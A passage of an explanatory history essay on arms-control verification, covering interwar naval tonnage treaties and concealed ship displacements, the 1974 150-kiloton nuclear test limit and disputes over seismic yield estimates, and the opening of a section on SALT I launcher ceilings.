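Suppose a long-range cruiser needs 3,000 tons of fuel and boiler water, while a short-range one needs 1,000. The table compares three possible rules, each of which gives the two ships the same average weight.

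| Rule | Long-range ship, without fuel | Short-range ship, without fuel | Short-range advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 tons, fuel not counted | 10,000 tons | 10,000 tons | none |
| 11,000 tons, tanks half full | 9,500 tons | 10,500 tons | 1,000 tons |
| 12,000 tons, tanks full | 9,000 tons | 11,000 tons | 2,000 tons |

Excluding fuel from the tonnage limit therefore favoured navies that needed long range, above all the US Navy. Long-range ships were still at some disadvantage, because larger fuel tanks needed a larger hull, and the steel in that hull counted toward the limit. If the extra structure weighed 300 tons, a long-range cruiser would have 9,700 of its 10,000 tons left for everything else.

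The definition was also less precise than it looked. Hansard (1931), the record of British parliamentary debates, shows that in January 1931 a member of Parliament asked how the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, calculated the weight of a ship's crew and stores. The answer was that the Admiralty allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings and did not know what other navies allowed. At that rate a crew of 700 weighs 100 tons, so even a large difference in how navies counted crew weight would hardly matter. Ammunition was heavier, and the Admiralty also did not know how other navies counted it.

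Older ships kept the tonnage figures their own countries had given them. As a minister confirmed in Hansard (1929), the Navy List showed standard displacement only for ships completed since the treaty. The national totals therefore combined figures that navies had calculated in different ways.

Some navies exploited loopholes in the treaties. When the United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, it could not produce a workable design at 33,000 tons. It decided that the 3,000-ton allowance for protecting old ships also covered the new carriers, and listed them at 33,000 tons although they displaced 36,000. According to a reader of the same blog, the Americans also left half of one cruiser class's ammunition out of the tonnage calculation by calling it an emergency reserve.

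### How the maximum became the normal size

Navies soon adopted the treaty limits of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns as the standard cruiser design. A navy that built smaller cruisers risked having them meet stronger opponents. Since the treaty set no total for cruisers, cost was the only reason to build below the limits.

Britain suffered most from this, although it had suggested the limit. Seventy cruisers at 10,000 tons came to 700,000 tons, more than its allowance for capital ships, and it could not afford them. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, Britain proposed a separate class of light cruisers limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. Seventy of those would still have totalled 525,000 tons. The United States wanted a total of about 250,000 tons, which suited its building plans, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019). The conference ended without an agreement.

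Battleships followed the same pattern. The treaty's replacement schedule for Italy, which ibiblio reproduces, set the first three new ships at 35,000 tons each. When Italy finally began two battleships in October 1934, the naval correspondent of *The Times* reported that they would "attain the maximum", according to Papers Past's *Sea Terror*. Britain tried three times to lower the limit, including proposals for 28,500 tons in 1927 and 25,000 in 1930. The Americans refused each time because they thought smaller ships would be inadequate for a war in the Pacific.

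The limits also encouraged navies to shift from capital ships to carriers. In 1922 navies had nearly filled their allowances for capital ships but had hardly used those for carriers. Somogyi and Blanton argue that this gap, along with the chance to reuse hulls, did much to encourage carrier building. Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga* into carriers, and Britain converted two light battlecruisers. The treaty, which mainly limited battleships, thus helped to develop the ships that later replaced them as the most important warships. But aircraft were improving anyway, and Britain had already begun a purpose-built carrier in 1918.

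The limits also affected carrier design. After counting its two conversions at 33,000 tons each, the United States had 69,000 tons left, enough for only two carriers of the maximum size. It chose 15,000 tons for the *Ranger*, its first ship designed as a carrier from the start. The original treaty did not count carriers of 10,000 tons or less, so until 1930 Japan could build them without using up its allowance. In 1929 it began a small carrier, the *Ryūjō*, which needed repeated alterations to make it stable and seaworthy.

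### The 1930 limits on smaller warships

The Depression made governments more willing to compromise. In London in 1930, the five powers extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, although France and Italy could still use their unused building allowances from earlier years. The United States, Britain and Japan also scrapped or disarmed a total of nine capital ships, which left them with 15, 15 and 9 respectively.

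The same three countries accepted totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the figures. Destroyers were small, fast ships of up to 1,850 tons. The treaty classed cruisers as heavy if they had guns above 6.1 inches and light if they did not.

| Class | United States, tons | British Commonwealth, tons | Japan, tons | Japan as a share of the US total |
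| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan therefore got almost exactly the 70 percent it had wanted in 1921, though not for heavy cruisers or battleships. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers, so its lead over Japan in that class would grow slowly.

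Under the new rules, navies put more weapons on the types of ship they could still build. A light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons, so designers fitted large hulls with many 6-inch guns. The treaty also exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan planned 20 torpedo boats of 535 tons and gave the first ones three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, a heavy armament for such a small hull. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, within weeks of entering service. The navy rebuilt the class with lighter guns and half the torpedo tubes, cancelled the remaining 16 boats and checked the stability of its other recent ships.

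France and Italy refused to join this part of the treaty, and both were building new types of ship between a destroyer and a cruiser. The other three therefore included an early example of an escalator clause. If an outsider's new ships threatened one of the three, that country could raise its own totals after explaining why, and the other two could then make proportionate increases.

### Who exceeded the limits, and who noticed

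Several navies built ships that were heavier than they admitted. The actual figures below are approximate, and sources differ by a few hundred tons.

| Ships | Stated tons | Actual tons | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, US carriers | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% |
| *Mogami* class, Japanese cruisers | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% |
| *Zara* class, Italian cruisers | 10,000 | 11,500 | 15% |
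| *Gneisenau*, German battleship | 26,000 | 32,000 | 23% |
| *Bismarck*, German battleship | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% |

Japan's *Mogami* class shows how a limit on total tonnage can reward a navy for understating the size of its ships. According to Navypedia, the Japanese navy had 50,955 tons left for light cruisers and planned four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450. If it had declared 11,000 tons for each, it could have built only four, and all of them would have exceeded the limit on individual ships. The cruisers originally carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns each, which made them light cruisers under the treaty. From 1939, when the treaty no longer bound Japan, the navy replaced these with ten 8-inch guns.

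Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty because the 1919 peace settlement had already restricted its navy much more severely. In 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build up to 35 percent of British strength if it observed the same limits on individual ships. For capital ships, that meant about 184,000 tons against the British allowance of 525,000. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study points out that this limit constrained Hitler little, because Germany would have needed years to build so many ships anyway. According to testimony on the Battleship Bismarck Website, Admiral Erich Raeder, the German navy's commander, said at the Nuremberg trials that the decision not to compete with Britain had pleased him and the whole navy. He thought it would let them build up gradually on a solid foundation.

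The treaties relied on each navy to report its own ships. Under the 1922 rules it had to give the dates of construction, the standard displacement and three dimensions: length, width and draught (how deep the hull sits in the water). Nobody had a right to inspect. Other navies could check the length and width from photographs or a port visit, but the draught was harder to see. If the shape of the hull stays the same, the weight of a ship is roughly proportional to

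length × width × draught

A navy could pass off an 11,000-ton cruiser that drew 18 feet as an 8,500-ton ship by claiming a draught of about 14 feet. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent before the deception became obvious. The excess on the *Mogami* class was very close to that figure.

A September 1938 report in the newspaper archive Papers Past said that British and American experts had long believed Japan was putting too many heavy weapons on slim, fast hulls. Yet the report still called the *Mogami*s "8500-ton" cruisers. The experts had seen that the published weight and armament were hard to reconcile, but apparently took this as evidence of unsafe design rather than a false weight. The *Tomozuru* had shown that they were partly right.

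Britain also had reasons not to look closely at German ships. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, doubts about the *Bismarck* would have been inconvenient for a government trying to appease Hitler, and expensive if they led Britain to build larger ships. The title of Maiolo (1996), an article on British naval intelligence, includes the quotation *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'*, which suggests that at least one observer was less trusting.

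According to the website Navy General Board, an accusation would have had diplomatic consequences far beyond naval matters, so the democracies needed more than suspicion, and they had no solid evidence. Under the later nuclear ceilings, the parties could at least count missile launchers by satellite.

### Japan's exit and the escalator clause

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The treaty required two years' notice, so the limits lasted until the end of 1936. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931, and its military leaders increasingly saw the naval ratio as an obstacle to an empire in Asia.

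When the powers met again in London in December 1935, Japan proposed a "common upper limit" that would give all three large navies the same maximum. The chief American delegate explained his country's refusal in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (Davis, 1936). The United States and Britain had to defend possessions in several oceans, while Japan could concentrate its fleet near home, so equal fleets would have made Japan superior in its own waters. Japan's delegates walked out within a few weeks.

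The disagreement between Japan and the United States was hard to settle because no tonnage ratio could give both countries the security they wanted. With 60 percent of American tonnage, Japan feared an American fleet advancing across the Pacific. If Japan had been allowed equal tonnage, the United States could not have defended the Philippines.

The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* contains no national tonnage totals, because only Britain and the United States were willing to keep them. The treaty kept the battleship limit at 35,000 tons, lowered the limit for new carriers to 23,000 tons and, until 1943, limited new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns. Over the same period it banned new capital ships between 10,000 and 17,500 tons, so that navies could not evade the cruiser limit by building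 slightly larger ships and classifying them as capital ships.

The new treaty required more disclosure. Each party had to announce its building programme every year and supply details of each ship, including its engine power and speed, at least four months before starting construction. This gave rivals time to respond, though they still had no right to inspect.

The parties also wrote an escalator clause for battleships, carriers and submarines. If a country outside the treaty ordered or built a ship above the limits, any party could take the following steps.

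1. It notified the others, stating exactly how far it wanted to exceed the limits and why.
2. The parties consulted, and tried to keep the departures as small as possible.
3. After three months, each party could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required, unless they had agreed otherwise.

The limit on guns was 14 inches, as Britain had asked, but it would rise to 16 if any of the five Washington powers failed to accept it by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the Americans gave their new battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had already committed itself to 14-inch guns for its first new class, the *King George V*.

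By 1938 Japan was refusing to give details of its new battleships, and the three parties began talks on 31 March about using the escalator clause. The United States wanted a new limit of at least 45,000 tons. Britain worried about the cost and whether its docks could hold such ships. They settled on 45,000 tons, but Britain told Italy, which joined the treaty that December, that it did not intend to build ships over 40,000 tons unless another European country did, according to the Auckland Star's *Naval Treaty* (1938).

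Japan's secret battleship, the *Yamato*, displaced more than 60,000 tons. The escalator clause had let the other navies respond without abandoning the treaty, but they had to guess how large an increase they needed and guessed too low. Britain withdrew from the naval treaties in September 1939, at the start of the war with Germany.

### Did the treaties work?

The three largest navies began no battleships between 1922 and 1937 except the two permitted to Britain, a long pause for a weapon that had been growing larger and more expensive every few years. The treaties probably capped battleship size in practice too. Until the ceiling rose in 1938, every openly declared design was smaller than the *Hood*, which Britain had completed before the Washington treaty.

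The treaty saved money, but the amount is hard to measure because some of the cuts would have happened anyway. Britain lacked the sailors and money to keep all its old ships in service, and Congress might well have refused to pay for Wilson's fleet. The treaty still made these cuts safer, since each government could see that its rivals were cutting as well.

Historians have long disagreed about the Washington Conference. Goldstein and Maurer (1994), in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, cite Harold and Margaret Sprout, two historians of American sea power, who concluded that it prevented an arms race but left the democracies at a disadvantage. The Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), based on John Jordan's book *Warships After Washington*, is more favourable. It argues that the treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five countries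 fairly well, and that it is unreasonable to call it a failure just because the Second World War followed.

As critics say, the rules favoured governments willing to lie. Japanese, Italian and German officers could add armour or guns that an honest rival had to leave out. But most known excesses were between 15 and 30 percent, and Naval Gazing argues that the treaties also limited the cheating. An opponent with a 12,000-ton cruiser declared at 10,000 tons is less dangerous than one with a 20,000-ton cruiser and 10-inch guns. A false figure can hide some extra weight but not a ship of twice the size, at least while the builder still wants to appear to comply. Japan hid the much larger *Yamato* only after it had left the treaty system and stopped supplying figures.

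The complaints by Japan and its rivals that the tonnage ratio favoured the other side are also doubtful. Japan's economy was 18 percent as large as America's, but the treaty allowed it 60 percent as much capital ship tonnage. In an unrestricted race, Japan would probably have fallen much further behind. The promise not to fortify Pacific islands more clearly benefited Japan, because it made American bases such as Guam and the Philippines harder to defend.

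The charge that the treaties left the United States unprepared is weaker, because the US fleet was below its treaty limits for much of the period and Congress could have paid for more ships without breaking them. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study blames public support for naval reductions, which had become so strong that American negotiators could not credibly threaten Japan with a new arms race in 1935. The treaties may have encouraged that support. They also gave admirals an agreed fleet size to ask for, which, as Naval Gazing points out, may have protected navies from the deeper cuts that armies and air forces suffered.

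The pause probably did its most lasting damage in the shipyards. Britain's private firms lost much of their ability to build battleships during 15 years with almost no orders, which made rearmament slower and more expensive. David Beatty, an admiral in the British delegation at Washington, had wanted the powers to keep building at a reduced pace instead of stopping, but he lost the argument.

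## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In July 1974 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each underground nuclear weapon test to a yield of 150 kilotons. That is the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

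The US and Soviet governments could use seismometers to estimate the size of each other's tests from thousands of kilometres away, whereas the interwar navies had relied on each other's declarations. But the American estimates of Soviet tests contained a large error, and for most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of cheating, though the Soviets were probably keeping to the limit.

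### Why 150 kilotons

The treaty limited the yield of each test, but each country could carry out as many tests as it liked and could deploy weapons of any size. A government that could not test a large weapon at full power would presumably be less confident in a new design. In *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the White House said in 1976 that the treaty removed the possibility of testing weapons "beyond the fractional-megaton range".

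The 150-kiloton limit came from bargaining within the US government. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer before the Soviet side could answer, after learning that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. The highest figure interfered least with American weapons programmes. Verification does not explain the choice, because seismic stations abroad could readily monitor any of the three levels.

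The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage. Large underground explosions in Nevada had caused damage in Las Vegas, and testing on Amchitka, an Alaskan island, was politically difficult. The Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, where American experts thought it had conducted underground tests of up to about 3,000 kilotons. Nixon and Brezhnev also wanted an agreement to announce at their summit, since they could not yet agree on long-range missiles.

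The limit did not take effect until April 1976, to allow time for a companion treaty on peaceful explosions, such as those for digging canals. Without that treaty, either country could have passed off a large weapon test as a peaceful explosion. The companion treaty also limited single peaceful explosions to 150 kilotons, and it limited groups set off together to a total of 1,500 kilotons.

This delay gave both countries nearly two years to test larger weapons. The United States tested prototypes with yields two to seven times the coming limit, or roughly 300 to 1,000 kilotons. In 1987 the director of Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, testified that high-yield tests just before the deadline had provided enough data to certify the warheads for the MX and Trident II missiles and the B83 bomb. He assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

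### Fourteen years without ratification

Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists. International law also gave both countries a reason to comply, because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose unless it has made clear that it will not ratify. Complying was fairly easy, since both governments had probably completed the large tests they most needed.

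The delay in ratification came mainly from the United States. President Jimmy Carter wanted a complete ban on testing and withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Supporters of a ban feared that opponents would use the ratification debate to attach conditions that would rule one out. Ronald Reagan's administration opposed a complete ban and said it needed better verification before it could ratify even the 150-kiloton limit. Between 1976 and 1990, the United States carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278.

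### How to estimate a yield from seismic waves

An underground explosion sends out waves much like those from an earthquake. To estimate its yield, seismologists take four steps.

1. They record the P waves, which arrive first. These travel through the body of the Earth by compressing and stretching the rock, much as sound travels through air.
2. At each station they calculate a magnitude, log(A ÷ T) + C. A is the size of the largest swing in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for distance.
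3. They average the results from many stations, because local geology can strengthen or weaken the waves.
4. They convert the average magnitude into a yield, using a formula drawn from explosions of known size.

The formula for the last step is

magnitude = a + b × log(yield in kilotons) + bias correction

The logarithms are to base 10. American seismologists derived the constants a and b from US tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep beneath both sites is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well. The same explosion therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, and the bias correction has to allow for the difference.

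The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives the difference as about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units and uses 0.35 in its calculations for Soviet tests. The US government kept its own values of a and b secret. The example below assumes a = 4.1 and a slope of b = 0.75.

- In Nevada, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of 4.1 + 0.75 × 2.18, or 5.73.
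- In Kazakhstan, the same test has a magnitude of 5.73 + 0.35, or 6.08.
- An analyst who applies the Nevada formula without a correction calculates log(yield) as (6.08 − 4.1) ÷ 0.75, or 2.64. That gives a yield of about 440 kilotons.

The legal test appears to be almost three times its real size. The value of a makes no difference to this result, because

apparent yield ÷ true yield = 10^(uncorrected bias ÷ slope)

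The slope and the bias both matter, as the following table shows for a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons.

| Uncorrected bias, magnitude units | Apparent yield if the slope is 0.75 | Apparent yield if the slope is 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.175 | 257 kt | 235 kt |
| 0.30 | 377 kt | 323 kt |
| 0.35 | 439 kt | 367 kt |
| 0.40 | 512 kt | 417 kt |

The 1965 LONGSHOT test gives a rough check on these values. The United States set off the 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times too high. With a slope of 0.75, that implies a bias of 0.43, slightly above the range for Kazakhstan. One test at a different site can't establish the bias for Kazakhstan, but it shows that the formula could be wrong by this much, and American seismologists knew this a decade before the limit took effect.

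### Random error and accidental breaches

Yield estimates also vary at random. US officials described the uncertainty as a "factor of two", which means that about 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half should fall between 118 and 190.

Seismologists can reduce random error by combining P waves with other types of wave. If several methods are independent and have the same uncertainty factor, then

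combined factor = single factor^(1 ÷ √number of methods)

Combining two methods reduces a factor-of-2 uncertainty in a yield estimate to about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to about 1.5. Waves that travel near the surface are especially useful because they mostly avoid the hot rock beneath Nevada, so comparing them with P waves also helps reveal the bias it causes.

Weapon designers cannot predict yields exactly either, a problem the Soviet side raised during the negotiations. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a weapon expected to yield 145 kilotons that turns out to be more powerful. The two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. This understanding, which FAS reproduces, later became known as the "whoops" clause.

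A convincing accusation therefore needed an estimate well above 150 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment compared this to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, which police do not enforce against a driver recorded at 58.7. It suggested that an estimate of 180 to 190 kilotons would be enough to conclude that a violation was likely. A government testing at that level would still risk detection, however, because random error might just as easily make a 185-kiloton test look like one of well over 200.

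### The accusations of cheating

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a bias correction, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. If the full correction was 0.35 magnitude units, and magnitude rose by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, a legal 150-kiloton test would still have appeared to be 257 kilotons after half the correction.

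The government increased the correction several times over the next decade, but from 1981 until 1990 it repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the charges on a failure to account properly for the geology of the two countries' test sites. Jack Evernden, of the US Geological Survey, had written a report on the problem for the arms control agency in 1977.

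Other evidence supports their explanation. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues estimated the yields of the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986, using a correction of 0.35 and, where available, surface waves. The estimates ranged from 140 to 161 kilotons and averaged 149.7, about what one would expect if the Soviet Union was testing up to the limit. With a smaller correction, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but so did about as many American tests when measured the same way. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory with no obvious reason to favour the Soviet Union, also concluded that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with compliance.

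The accusers had a better argument than the raw yield estimates. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, compared Soviet tests at the same site with one another, so the difference from Nevada did not matter. Tests after 1978 appeared to be about twice as powerful as those from 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were near 150 kilotons, the later ones were near 300. If the later tests were legal, the Soviet Union had spent more than two years testing at no more than half the limit, which the paper considered implausible. The Soviet Union was also deploying new missiles with very powerful warheads, so it had a motive to cheat.

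However, there are innocent explanations for the increase. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that yields in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and that the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. The rush to test before April 1976 may also have left Soviet designers with less need for large tests right afterwards. The Soviet government later agreed to let American scientists measure explosions at the Kazakhstan site. If it had been cheating there for years, it would have had good reason to refuse, because the measurements would also have made estimates of its past tests more accurate.

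American officials also misused the statistics. A Defense Department witness told the Senate that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have had a yield as high as 300. This was possible, but the chance of a 300-kiloton test appearing to be 150 or less was under one in 40. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that the chance of three such tests in a row escaping notice was about one in 64,000. This figure is too low because it treats the errors as independent, when most of the uncertainty came from the unknown bias, which affected every test at a site in the same way. However, American estimates were too high, so a constant error would not have helped the Soviet Union cheat.

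### Why the dispute lasted so long

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute lasted because it was useful to opponents of a complete test ban. Opponents could argue that if the United States could not verify a 150-kiloton limit, it could hardly verify a ban on much smaller explosions. The agencies that judged whether a limit was verifiable also opposed further limits, which gave them a conflict of interest.

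The failure to ratify also prolonged the doubts. The original treaty required the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The United States would not ratify because its estimates were uncertain, so it did not receive the data that could have reduced the uncertainty. The exchange took place in June 1988. The Heritage Foundation had objected, reasonably, that the Soviet Union could provide false yields.

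Neither Gregory van der Vink nor Christopher Paine was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the congressional study that challenged the administration, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But they also cited Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in Reagan's Defense Department when he wrote in 1988 that officials hoping to slow progress towards a ban regarded the limitations of the administration's preferred measuring system as "virtues". This is strong evidence that some officials wanted delay, though others may have sincerely believed that the Soviet Union was cheating.

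### The 1988 experiment and the new protocol

The Reagan administration preferred a system called CORRTEX, which used a cable lowered into a hole about ten metres from the device. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. The administration expected the result to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

At around 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between the device and the CORRTEX cable changed the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. Inspectors also could not use CORRTEX on secret tests, because they had to know where to drill. The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismic methods could be as accurate once scientists had calibrated them with a few explosions of known yield.

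In 1988 the two countries tried both approaches in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test at its own site. At the American test, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit. Soviet seismologists, using the distant measurements that US officials had dismissed as unreliable, estimated 140, the yield the Americans had planned. Even a reading of 163 is well within CORRTEX's margin of error for a 140-kiloton explosion, so the readings did not establish a violation, but the Soviet news agency TASS reported that an American instrument had registered an American violation. US officials now had to make the same argument about uncertainty that Soviet officials had been making for years.

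A Soviet journal then published the yields of many past tests. Four of these yields could be compared with signals recorded at a seismic station in Norway, and all four agreed to within a factor of 1.3. The sample was small, and the yields were the Soviet Union's own figures. Still, by February 1990 the US government had stopped describing the violations as "likely" and said only that past evidence had suggested them.

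The two governments agreed on a new verification protocol in June 1990. It gave each side the right to make extra checks, including measurements with a cable near the explosion, on tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons. The Arms Control Association lists seismic monitoring and on-site inspection among the other methods. Because the threshold was only a third of the 150-kiloton limit, a country could not avoid inspectors by declaring a yield slightly below the limit.

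The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The last Soviet test had taken place on 24 October, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet weapon test under the new rules.

### What the limit did to weapons

The limit made it harder to develop new high-yield warheads. The Heritage Foundation complained that the limit forced the United States to use older designs for the MX and Trident II warheads, because those were the only ones engineers had been able to test at full power. Designers also could not test new weapons of several hundred kilotons that might have used less plutonium or uranium, and they could not fully test a repair to an old weapon if the test required more than 150 kilotons.

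The two countries could develop smaller weapons much as before, and could still work on larger ones by testing them at reduced yield. In a thermonuclear weapon, a small fission explosion sets off a second, more powerful stage. Designers could test the first stage with a smaller or less energetic second stage and then calculate how the full weapon would behave. This left some uncertainty, which better methods of calculation reduced. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the test treaties had not prevented either country from developing new types of warheads and bombs, and found no decline in the number of tests.

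Better missile accuracy also made high yields less important. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield. A missile that lands half as far from its target therefore needs only an eighth of the yield to do the same damage, so a 150-kiloton warhead can replace one of 1,200 kilotons. The treaty did not restrict this substitution. The Heritage Foundation replied that accuracy could not always make up for yield, for example against very strongly protected targets.

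It is hard to say how much the limit changed the weapons that either country built, because missile accuracy would almost certainly have improved without the treaty. The limit probably did hold back full-power testing of large new designs. The United States says it complied throughout, and the Heritage Foundation probably would not have objected to the limit if it had no effect.

### Testing restraint in 2026

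The Office of Technology Assessment had suggested lowering the limit in stages. The two countries could start at 10 kilotons, which existing methods could monitor with high confidence, and build a network to monitor explosions of one or two kilotons before going lower. Instead, governments went straight from the 150-kiloton limit to a ban. Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests in 1992, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

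That treaty has still not entered into force, although 179 countries have ratified it, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in September 2026. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States, Russia and China are among those refusing to ratify. Restraint on testing depends largely on voluntary moratoriums. Hall (2026) notes in *30 years later* that India and Pakistan last tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2017.

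These moratoriums now look less secure. In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. In November 2026 Robert Floyd, head of the test-ban treaty's organisation, warned that a new test could have a "domino effect", according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

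The current suspicions concern explosions far below 150 kilotons. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment to help detect decoupled tests, which China is alleged to conduct. In these tests, a large underground cavity muffles the explosion and can make its low-frequency seismic signal up to 70 times smaller. According to the 1988 congressional study, decoupling was not a credible way to hide explosions above 10 kilotons, so it offers little help to anyone trying to exceed the old limit. The 1974 treaty renews automatically every five years unless one party gives notice, and it would probably still restrict the size of any new American or Russian test.

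## Ceilings on nuclear missiles and missile defences

In Moscow on 26 May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements on the deployment of weapons, two years before they agreed on the 150-kiloton test limit. The agreements followed two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, but by 1985 the United States had nearly doubled the number of warheads on its missiles and the Soviet Union had more than quadrupled its own. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty capped defences against such missiles, and those defences stayed small for 30 years.

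### What SALT I froze

The Interim Agreement covered launchers for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). A launcher is the silo or submarine tube from which a missile is fired. The Arms Control Association gives the limits for each side.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
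| SLBM launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Maximum SLBM launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Maximum modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

A country could increase its submarine launchers from the starting level to the maximum only by dismantling one older launcher for each new one, so the totals stayed the same. The agreement was to last five years. The official US account, in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021), calls it a "holding action" while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement.

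The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 38 percent more launchers than the United States. A history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office notes that the Americans had more warheads and more accurate missiles. They also had about three times as many long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover. The freeze had little effect on the United States, which had no plans to build more launchers in those five years. *Special SALT BriefNotes*, a set of American briefing notes from May 1972, admitted that the Soviets might not have intended to build more either.

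The negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. A silo is a large hole that takes months to dig, and a submarine's missile tubes are visible in the shipyard. But a spare missile could be in any warehouse, and a warhead is hidden under the missile's nose cone. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. Truck-mounted missiles would have been much harder to count, so the United States wanted to ban them. The Soviet Union refused, and the agreement did not cover them.

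Both sides could replace old missiles with better ones, but they could not increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. Silo size was a loose proxy for missile size, and a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more volume. The agreement forbade converting silos for light missiles to hold modern heavy ones, but the two sides failed to agree on what made a missile "heavy". The Soviet Union later replaced many of its light SS-11s with the considerably larger SS-19, which carried up to six warheads.

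### Why the agreement left out MIRV

A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, lets one missile attack several targets. The main rocket lifts a small platform with its own engines and computer. The platform releases one warhead towards its target, adjusts its course and releases the next. Some earlier missiles, such as the American Polaris A-3, carried three warheads, but all three fell around the same target.

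The United States put its first MIRVed ICBMs on alert in August 1970, during the negotiations. The Soviet Union had not yet tested the technology. It was about five years behind, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*.

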